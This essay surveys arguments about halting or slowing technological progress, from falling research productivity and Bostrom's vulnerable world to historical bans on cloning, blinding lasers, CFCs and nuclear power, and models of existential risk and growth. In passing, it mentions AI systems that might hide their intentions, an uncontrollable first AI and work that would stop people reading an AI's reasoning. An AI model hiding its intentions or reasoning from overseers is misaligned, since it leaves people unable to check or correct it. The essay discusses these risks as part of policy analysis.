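Progress could also fade without any disaster. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measured research productivity by dividing the yearly percentage improvement in a technology by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the end of the data this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. With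 research productivity falling by about 5% a year, the country had to double its research effort roughly every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

Part of this fall comes from measuring progress in percentages. A 1% improvement adds far more transistors to a modern chip than to one from 1971, so we should expect it to take more work. If the number of researchers merely stopped growing, technology in their model would keep improving without limit, though by a smaller percentage each year.

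A shrinking number of researchers is more serious, as Jones showed in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Suppose the population falls by 1% a year and the number of researchers falls with it. All the research that anyone will ever do then adds up to only 100 years of work by today's researchers, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … equals 100. Technology approaches a ceiling, which is

(1 + kg/n)^(1/k)

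times today's level. Here g is the current yearly rate of improvement, n is the yearly rate at which the population falls, and k is the percentage by which research productivity falls each time technology improves by 1%. Bloom and colleagues estimate that k is about 3 for the American economy. If g is 2% and n is 1%, technology never reaches even twice its present level. If ideas didn't get harder to find at all, the ceiling would still be only 7.4 times today's level.

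This would happen very slowly. If the population shrank by 1% a year, it would take about seven centuries to fall from 8 billion to 8 million, and birth rates could recover at any time. The decline also hasn't begun. In 2024 the United Nations projected that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. But Jones also finds that a society that waits too long to encourage larger families can become trapped in decline.

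AI makes this kind of stagnation less likely because the researchers in Jones's model don't have to be human. In 2026 AI systems do a growing share of research, and their number depends on chips and electricity rather than births. How much this helps depends on whether some of the work still needs people. Suppose AI takes over 90% of it at negligible cost, but the remaining 10% takes as much human time as before. Each human researcher could then achieve ten times as much, but a population shrinking by 1% a year would cancel this gain in about 230 years. If AI could do everything, including running experiments and building its own hardware, human population would no longer limit progress. But if ideas kept getting harder to find, the amount of research done by AI would have to keep growing.

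A lasting ban on advanced AI would bring back the original problem, so anyone who wants it to last for centuries should have another answer to falling birth rates.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

A world authority could stop research deliberately. Bostrom makes the best-known argument for building institutions that powerful in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though he wants research to continue. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided one so far through luck rather than caution, and he points out that we can't uninvent a technology.

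As an example of a black ball, he imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could try to suppress the secret, but other physicists would rediscover it, and nobody could remove all the metal and glass from the world. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make, but nobody knew this before doing the physics.

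Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

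Besides a cheap weapon, a black ball could be a technology that rewards whichever country attacks first, or one that gives billions of people a small profit from something whose combined effects are ruinous. An experiment could also have a hidden flaw. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misunderstood how one form of lithium would behave.

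Bostrom calls ending invention altogether "hardly realistic". He writes that permanent stagnation, even if possible, would itself be an existential catastrophe. He also expects little from changing people's motives. Halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from cheap weapons by only 5% or 10%, because the remaining half would be more than enough to destroy it with many such weapons.

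Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing and global governance. In the most extreme form of preventive policing, everyone would wear a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones. Software would watch the recordings, and officers would step in if someone seemed to be preparing an attack. He estimates that at about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Policing could not stop governments from misusing a technology, so the world would also need a body able to make them comply. For example, it might order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check.

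He thinks research could safely continue with both in place, even if the urn contains black balls. The system is meant to make a halt unnecessary. But a government that could watch everyone could also end research, and its rulers might want to if they saw new inventions as a threat to their power.

Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help despots survive rebellions and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He calls a world government a "single point of failure", since if a harmful ideology took hold there, people might never be able to try an alternative. He claims that the possibility of a black ball counts in favour of stronger institutions, but not that the benefits outweigh these dangers.

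He thinks waiting until the danger is obvious might be too late. Governments have accepted for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they have only partly disarmed. He suggests that a state could build a surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. This would shorten the delay in an emergency, but a future tyrant could also switch the system on.

### Whether an indefinite AI pause would need a police state

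Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize essayists, argued in 2023 that trying to stop AI indefinitely could lead to much the same kind of state. He put the chance of an "indefinite pause", in which society delays advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date, at between 10% and 50%. Governments might impose one openly, keep extending a temporary pause, or add regulations until development became impractical. Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett thought an AI pause would also tend to last, because nobody could prove that a new system wasn't hiding its intentions.

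He then argued that the longer a pause lasted, the more force it would take to maintain. Tax havens survive because countries profit from undercutting their neighbours, and a country would gain much more from advanced AI. Breaking the ban would also become cheaper. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made hardware ten times as expensive, progress at that rate would bring the price back down within about a decade.

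Better algorithms would cut the cost further. The computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months, by one estimate. If hardware and algorithms both kept improving at these rates, they would cancel the tenfold price rise in about two years. Preventing better algorithms would mean controlling what people write and share. Barnett therefore concluded, though he was uncertain, that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state.

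People who favour narrower controls reply that the ban would slow progress below Barnett's rates. Investors and talented researchers would leave a field where they couldn't sell anything, and the most advanced chips depend on a handful of companies that governments could regulate. Countries have also restricted single technologies for about half a century without becoming dictatorships. Barnett has conceded that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for 50 years, so the dispute is mainly about longer periods, for which there is little historical evidence.

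Over centuries, Barnett has the stronger case, because a control that depends on rare and expensive equipment works only while it stays rare and expensive. But a police state might not last either. To last a thousand years, an institution has to persuade each new generation to maintain it, and a hated government may be worse at this than an ordinary regulator with public support.

Another reply is that governments and voters would abandon an AI ban before they accepted constant surveillance. If so, an indefinite ban is more likely to fail than to produce a tyranny. Barnett accepts that his argument can be read as showing that a long ban isn't feasible, and thinks it counts against campaigning for one either way. But as with other leaky bans, a ban that later fails could still cause a delay worth having.

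Tyranny is still a real risk, however. Barnett noted that about 26% of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies, and that political habits can outlast the regime that formed them. More than three decades after reunification, eastern Germans still vote differently from western Germans. Foreign armies, competition from freer countries and the flight of refugees to other countries have all helped bring down tyrannies. A world government would face none of these pressures. Even a small chance of a permanent world tyranny would therefore be a serious danger, comparable to the catastrophes that the controls were supposed to prevent.

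This counts most heavily against controls that cover everyone's behaviour. Monitoring a few chip factories gives a government much less power over its critics than monitoring every home. Bostrom mentions limited measures for biology, such as having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He thinks these would offer only partial protection, since some black balls might require only common materials. Barnett, too, would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the evidence came close to showing that. The choice between narrow and broad controls depends on how likely narrow ones are to miss something fatal.

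### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill give a different reason for waiting. Once humanity has made the risk of destroying itself very low, they think it should spend a long time working out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. They call this period the "long reflection". MacAskill has suggested it might last a million years.

The long reflection would rule out only steps that close off other possible futures, so medicine, energy and most other fields could continue to advance. But somebody would have to decide which steps those are. If building an AI far more capable than any human counts as irreversible, the reflection would include a moratorium on AI and face Barnett's problem of enforcement for far longer than a few decades.

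Enforcing a period of reflection could also undermine it. People can only discover that their values are mistaken if they are free to argue and to try different ways of living. A government powerful enough to stop anyone on Earth from taking an irreversible step might suppress that freedom, or end the debate once it reached a conclusion the government liked. The proposal looks safer if nearly everyone supports waiting, so that little enforcement is needed, or if the forbidden steps are few, slow and easy to see. Launching a fleet of starships would probably meet that last condition, but training an AI on cheap hardware would not.

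### Choices and misfortunes

Nobody would choose a global collapse to end technological progress, but some choices, such as how many nuclear weapons to keep, affect how likely one is. Leaving coal in the ground could make it easier to recover from a collapse.

Stagnation would come from billions of decisions about careers and children, hardly any of them made with technology in mind. Governments could resist it by funding more research or helping parents, or hasten it by banning machines that might make up for a shortage of researchers. It would begin as a misfortune, but it could become close to a choice if people saw it coming for centuries and did nothing.

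Only a world authority could deliberately halt technological progress, but the choice would belong to whoever set up the authority or seized control of it. People born later would have no say in the decision, and if the authority were as stable as its founders hoped, they could not reverse it.

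## Single technologies that were stopped or delayed

Governments, scientists and voters have stopped or delayed many individual technologies without a collapse or a world authority. Two research projects have collected such cases to learn what makes restraint possible.

### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, describes the larger collection in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). It contains about 160 candidates for technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought them promising or inevitable. Maas has rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how far it might apply to AI, but he calls the ratings subjective and says many cases need much more investigation.

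His military examples include "death dust", radioactive material meant to poison an area, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

Many of the other cases had nothing to do with caution. People wove cloth for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733 to speed up the loom. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned the mills. Maas found real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases, and only those show whether people can stop a technology on purpose.

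AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to study. Jeffrey Heninger has completed three studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists more than ten other plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

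Heninger's geoengineering study for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates that spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth would cost $1–10 billion a year and, by mid-century, prevent $1–10 trillion a year in climate damage worldwide. A large country acting alone might gain around $10 billion a year, but none has tried.

Until 2006 scientists avoided writing about solar geoengineering, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, published an article on it, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments met more resistance. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) describes a balloon flight that Harvard researchers planned over Sweden in 2021. The flight would not have released any particles, but the project's advisory committee suspended it about a month after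 objections from several environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people.

Heninger thinks large countries are unwilling to deploy something that nobody has tested outdoors, so blocking the tests has blocked the technology. His estimate of the loss assumes that geoengineering is much less risky than continued warming. Many climate scientists would probably dispute that assumption, since most of them oppose geoengineering.

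In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. He points out that regulators get blamed if something they approve goes badly but get little credit if it goes well, and nobody holds them responsible for the benefits lost when they reject something.

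### Why the collections give no success rate

Both projects started with technologies that people had held back, so they can't show how often attempts at restraint succeed. That would take a list of all serious attempts, including the failures. Maas thinks his count is probably too low, because people forget weapons that were never built but remember failures of arms control. But people forget failed bans too, such as the bills in the United States Congress to outlaw the phonograph and the video recorder, which Sandberg mentions.

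Some of the technologies might never have worked. *Negative Case Selection*, a guide to choosing cases for a political science study, discusses a rule that researchers should count a non-event only if the event was possible. This is often hard to judge. A 1977 treaty banned military weather modification after the United States had seeded clouds during the Vietnam War. But cloud seeding was unreliable, and Sandberg says militarily useful weather control still doesn't exist. Maas warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a technology must have been unworkable because a government gave it up, an assumption that would rule out every case of restraint.

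Even a valuable technology may not give anyone in particular much incentive to develop it. Faster covid vaccines would have been worth a great deal to the world, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from them. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt his group's findings. He can't tell whether the incentive in the cases they studied was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

Restraint can also end after a researcher has recorded it as a success. *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (Chalmin, 2026), written for a group that campaigns against geoengineering, reports that research funding is rising massively. A CleanTechnica opinion piece (2026) complains that private companies are entering the field with hardly any regulation.

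### Cloned and gene-edited children

Nobody is known to have cloned a person in the 30 years since the birth of Dolly the sheep. The world has given up very little as a result. A few infertile couples might have had a genetically related child, and some bereaved parents might have wanted a copy of a child who had died. Enforcement of bans is patchy, and the United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning.

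Cloning is also dangerous. The Chinese researchers who announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in 2018 had implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two surviving infants. Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, includes the cloning of elite soldiers among the technologies that nobody has pursued, but each clone would need about 18 years to grow up before serving. Low demand and the danger to the child seem enough to explain why the bans have held.

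Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Since 2015, the United States Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of heritable genome editing.

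More people want genome editing than cloning, including couples who carry serious genetic diseases. But most of these couples can already avoid passing on the disease by having a clinic test their embryos and implant a healthy one, so holding back genome editing has done little harm so far.

Law and professional disapproval seem to have stopped some people who wanted to create babies from edited embryos. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and no birth is known to have followed. These restraints may face a stronger test, since American start-ups began raising money for embryo-editing research in 2025.

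### Blinding lasers and biological weapons

In the early 1990s, the United States was developing lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. In October 1995 a United Nations conference adopted a protocol that bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It came into force in 1998. Sandberg quotes the Red Cross, which called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before its use in battle. The 1868 ban covered exploding bullets.

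The protocol has no inspectors, but no army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular weapon in the 31 years since. Armies gave up little, because a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot them. They also kept lasers that measure distance, disable sensors or temporarily dazzle people. Low demand probably explains most of the restraint. Still, the Red Cross had thought these weapons were about to be produced and spread, so the protocol may have prevented some countries from buying them.

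At least one government wanted biological weapons much more. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development, production and stockpiling, but it too had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

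The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. It gave up little of value, because it had nuclear weapons and its leaders doubted that germs were useful in war. They also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that might help weaker enemies. So the decision shows only limited willingness to give up something valuable.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not restrain the Soviet Union, the country most determined to break it, for 20 years. Sandberg thinks the taboo against biological weapons has nevertheless limited their spread, at least for now. Heninger notes that no country openly has a biological weapons programme today, but no country openly had one at the height of the Soviet programme either.

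### Nuclear power and ozone-destroying chemicals

Nuclear power is the clearest case of people giving up something that powerful groups wanted. In the United States, local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and opposition spread from there. Regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction (Heninger's nuclear power study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation*, 2023), though no federal law ever banned new reactors. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Apart from two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, no reactor begun since 1978 has come into service.

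Heninger estimates the money and lives lost because of this. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If a fifth of that came from nuclear power instead of coal, and nuclear power were $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour, Americans would save $16 billion a year. The $20 is a rough guess, based partly on South Korea's much lower construction costs. Replacing the coal would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year by making the air cleaner. Replacing natural gas instead would save little money directly and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

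Elsewhere, voters and politicians ended nuclear power directly. After the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government wanted to build new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. According to one estimate that Heninger cites, closing half of Germany's plants cost $3.4 billion a year and caused 1,100 deaths a year, while the benefit from avoiding accidents and waste was $0.2 billion a year.

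German energy companies wanted to keep running their nuclear plants. According to Harrison, a 2010 law that let them do so for longer was expected to bring them about €73 billion in extra profits, and the government reversed it the following year. But Germans could still get electricity from other sources, and most of the harm from closing the plants was air pollution, which people rarely connect with a decision about reactors.

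Nielsen suspected that public opposition had reduced the commercial potential of nuclear power, and Korzekwa describes how this could have happened. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut construction costs by a steady proportion. When companies began building fewer reactors, they had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply, so nuclear power became less competitive.

Demand is now rising again as data centres need more power. The Nation (2026) reports that the American government is lending $1 billion to reopen the Three Mile Island plant for Microsoft. (The reactor that will restart is not the one that partly melted down in 1979.)

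Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays later that decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. They strengthened the protocol in 1990.

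CFCs were an unusually easy case for cooperation. Harrison reports that the United States would have gained about $3.5 trillion from following the Montreal Protocol, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country had joined. The gain would have come mainly from preventing skin cancer deaths. In the example of the 20 countries, by contrast, each country gained by going ahead with a harmful technology whatever the others did. The chemical company DuPont also came to support a treaty on CFCs when it realised it could profit from selling substitutes.

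The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and a fund helped poorer members switch to substitutes. Scientists can detect cheating by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The ban has largely held for more than three decades because substitutes let people keep their refrigerators without CFCs.

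### Controls that failed

In the early 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it. But programmers could send code across borders almost instantly. When Phil Zimmermann's encryption program spread abroad, prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned it into computers. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

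The controls had some effect, since for years American companies sold weaker encryption abroad than at home. But Evans, in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, points out that export controls assume a government can keep a technology from other people. That assumption is much harder to defend when the technology is knowledge or code.

During the Industrial Revolution, England banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating and restricted exports of textile machinery. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that these measures did not meaningfully slow the spread of English technology. The paper treats this as a sign that restricting a technology is hard when the economic gains are very large, but notes that there are few comparable cases.

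In both cases, a government tried to contain something that already existed. Heninger argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because people copying an invention know that it works and can learn from an existing design. Innovation also tends to depend on a few places with the right people, money and institutions, and if regulation destroys one of them, the work often doesn't move elsewhere. New nuclear reactors around the world, for example, are still of types that engineers developed before 1970.

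### Testing Sandberg's conditions

The table compares Sandberg's conditions for a workable ban (visible infrastructure, low demand and a single decision-maker) with the outcomes.

| Technology | Large, visible infrastructure? | Demand | Who decides | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No | Very low | Each country | No confirmed births in 30 years |
| Heritable genome editing | No | Low, perhaps rising | Each country | Three known births |
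| Blinding lasers | No | Low | Each country, under a treaty | No known regular use in 31 years |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Yes | High, but with substitutes | One government and its voters | No plants since 1990 |
| CFCs | Yes | High until substitutes arrived | A few large producers and a treaty | Mostly gone, with one large known breach |
| Biological weapons | No | High in the Soviet Union, lower elsewhere | Each country, without inspectors | A secret programme for about 20 years |
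| Strong encryption | No | High | One government, but programmers everywhere | Most controls gone within a decade |
| English machinery | Partly | High | One government, but buyers abroad | Spread anyway |

Low demand seems to matter most for lasting restraint. The bans on cloning and blinding lasers held even though neither technology needs large infrastructure and no single body controls either one. In the cases among these eight where demand was high, restraint lasted only when the infrastructure was visible and people could switch to a substitute.

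Nuclear weapons come closest to being a technology that was stopped. Sandberg says governments could not keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict the materials and key components, and political pressure did more than law to stop the weapons from spreading. Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s but formally gave up the option in 1968. About ten countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them. But many of the countries that could build them and haven't rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, which is a kind of substitute for having their own.

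Low demand from customers and regulators can also hold back a technology that companies want to sell. The biotechnology company Monsanto spent $5 million on a single advertising campaign for genetically modified crops in Europe. But the public turned against the crops, and Harrison reports that Europe now grows about 0.05% of the world's total.

A ban is easier to impose when a single authority decides, but it isn't more likely. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government committed the country to nuclear power without a public or parliamentary debate, and nuclear plants now supply about 70% of France's electricity. Creating a single authority is difficult when rivals must agree to it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports one lesson researchers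 have drawn, that rivals won't consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead.

Governments can sometimes find a point of control even when a technology spreads easily. In 2006 the United States barred banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. According to Sandberg, some people got around the rule, but it kept a gambling market aimed at Americans from growing.

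Sandberg worked out his conditions from many of the same cases, so their fit with these cases is weak evidence for them. A better test would use the conditions to predict the outcomes of bans he had not studied. The cases are also recent, and Heninger observes that most worldwide pauses have lasted only about 50 years.

### Whether norms can remove the wish to build something

Sandberg attributes the absence of cloned people to low demand. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord asks why demand is so low. He says that between about 1880 and 1920, intellectuals widely discussed eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and expected everyone to use the power to shape future generations once it existed. He says they would be bewildered to learn that scientists now have much of this power and hardly anyone uses it. Ord's explanation is that "we stopped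 wanting to do it", rather than that inspectors in every laboratory prevent it, as those intellectuals might imagine.

Ord thinks analysts underrate such changes because they expect people to act in their narrow self-interest. An economist who assumed this could not easily have predicted that British men would share the vote with women. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Ord, called him idealistic but agreed that assuming pure self-interest would have led to bad predictions. Ord hopes AI researchers will come to see some work as deeply wrong, especially work that stops people from reading an AI system's reasoning.

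The history of eugenics shows that a moral change can remove the wish to use a technology. It is weaker evidence that campaigners can produce such a change when they need one, because eugenics lost its respectability largely through Nazi crimes. Even then, some countries continued forced sterilisations for decades. The wish may not have gone entirely. By 2025 American companies were selling tests that rank embryos by predicted intelligence, and some parents were paying for them.

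Norms can also restrain people who still want to break them. Korzekwa thinks that if Pfizer had infected volunteers against the rules, it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived. He believes norms work best when they support enforceable regulations. But this pressure works only if others are likely to find out about the violation, and the Soviet weapons scientists worked in secret.

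Those scientists are a difficult case for Ord. Some had trained as doctors, and they must have known that most of the world found germ warfare abhorrent. Ken Alibek, a physician who helped run the programme before defecting, said he had believed the United States was secretly doing the same. A moral norm may be weakest between military rivals, because people can tell themselves they are only defending their country.

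A norm may also depend on a few respected people, as Crutzen showed when he broke the taboo on geoengineering research. Some people will violate even a norm that almost everyone accepts. If 10,000 people could clone a human and 99.9% of them thought it wrong, the remaining ten might produce a few illegal births. A norm with the same support would fail if each of those ten could instead release a weapon that spreads by itself.

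## Whether standing still is safe

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at the AI company OpenAI, think it is usually a mistake to slow technology as a whole for the sake of safety. Some people favour doing so because they believe fewer inventions would mean less danger. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier economic models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. Stagnation would be safe only if existing technology posed no risk, and thousands of nuclear weapons already exist. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

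### Crossing a dangerous range

Their argument, which the December 2024 draft sets out in full, starts with state risk. Suppose the yearly hazard, h, depends only on the level of technology, A. The cumulative hazard is then the sum of h over time:

H = ∫ h(A) dt.

The time the world spends between one level of technology and a slightly higher one is the distance between them, dA, divided by the speed of progress, dA/dt. Substituting this for dt gives

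H = ∫ h(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

Each level of technology therefore adds risk equal to its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends at that level. With faster progress, the world passes through the same levels but spends less time at each.

For example, suppose a range of technology levels carries a hazard of 0.2% a year and takes 100 years to cross. The chance of a catastrophe during the crossing is about 18%, as calculated earlier. At double speed, the crossing takes 50 years and the chance is about 9.5%. If progress stopped inside the range for 1,000 years, the wait alone would add 2 to H, giving a chance of about 86%. After 10,000 years, the chance of having survived would be about 2 in a billion, and if progress never resumed, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

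Faster progress also lowers the long-run risk even when the levels of technology ahead are more dangerous than the present one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe will be 0.1% a year for 50 years, then 0.4% a year for another 50, and then zero. If the world made the next ten years of progress overnight, the more dangerous stage would begin after 40 years. The chance of a catastrophe within 50 years would rise from 4.9% to 7.7%, but the chance of one ever happening would fall from 22.1% to 21.3%, because the world would have skipped ten years of 0.1% risk. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology even when concern for the long term is not.

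The benefit of speed depends on the hazard eventually falling towards zero fast enough for H to be finite. If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of progress doesn't change that. A permanent acceleration could still make a difference, because it can make H finite.

Going backwards would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk of catastrophe might be much lower at first, but people would then live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such shocks kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

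A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of an earlier version, objects that risk may still be low, with a very high peak ahead, so stopping before the peak would be quite different from stopping at it. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, but the chances from nuclear war and from climate change at only about 1 in 1,000 each. He expected most of the danger to come from future AI and engineered diseases. If progress stopped and only the nuclear and climate risks continued at the same rate, they would take about 9,000 years to add up to 1 in 6.

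With figures like these, halting technological progress could be fairly safe for a very long time, but people who meant to resume it eventually would still face the peak in risk.

### How wealth can buy safety

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should ever fall, and technology seems to have raised it over the past century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it would fall because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety.

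Economists have suggested that pollution follows a similar pattern, rising as a poor country industrialises and falling once its people can afford cleaner air. They call this the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

In the 2024 draft, a planner chooses the fraction x of potential consumption that people actually enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for systems that detect pandemics or by doing without a profitable but risky way of making something. The hazard is

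h = c · A^α · x^β,

where c is a constant. Because α is positive, better technology always raises the hazard unless people sacrifice more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is greater than α, which means that people could lower the hazard by holding their consumption steady and spending every further gain on safety.

What happens next depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much to people as the previous doubling. If γ is above 1, as many economists estimate, each doubling is worth less. At first the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rises. Once sacrifices begin, and if γ is above 1, the yearly rate at which the hazard falls approaches

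g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1),

where g is the growth rate of technology. A steady percentage fall keeps H finite, so humanity has some chance of never destroying itself. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, and catastrophe is certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world that starts in 1949, when nuclear war between the superpowers first became possible. With technology growing at 2% a year, the hazard reaches 0.1% a year today, peaks around the middle of this century and eventually falls by about 0.4% a year. In the simulation, the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because they chose some of the inputs to make the graph clear. The planner discounts the future at 2% a year, so the result doesn't depend on unusual concern for distant generations.

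In this simulation, a sudden ten-year advance in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a complete ten-year standstill would lower it by about 0.6 points. So a short general halt would do only a little harm, which a fairly small benefit from the delay would offset.

Very slow growth, however, would be fatal in the long run. With the simulation's numbers, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. If the number of researchers stopped growing and ideas kept getting harder to find at the rate seen in the United States, technology would keep growing, but only roughly with the cube root of time, and catastrophe would be certain in this model.

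### When the step itself is dangerous

A virus might escape from the laboratory studying it, or the first AI of a new kind might be uncontrollable. These are transition risks, and they undermine the case for speed because hurrying doesn't avoid any of the dangerous steps.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by making the yearly hazard vary with the speed of progress raised to a power z. Since H divides the yearly hazard by the speed, the total hazard for a given range of technology varies with speed to the power z − 1. The table applies this to the range above, with an 18% chance of catastrophe at normal speed.

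| Yearly hazard | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed | Permanent stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't depend on speed (z = 0) | 33% | 18% | 9.5% | Certain catastrophe in the end |
| Proportional to speed (z = 1) | 18% | 18% | 18% | No further risk |
| Proportional to speed squared (z = 2) | 9.5% | 18% | 33% | No further risk |

Charles Jones used the middle assumption in a 2016 model that he compared to Russian roulette. Each new technology is like a pull of the trigger, and waiting longer between pulls doesn't make any of them safer. In this model, a halt could prevent the risk entirely while a slowdown would leave it unchanged, which is a sharper distinction than people usually draw between the two.

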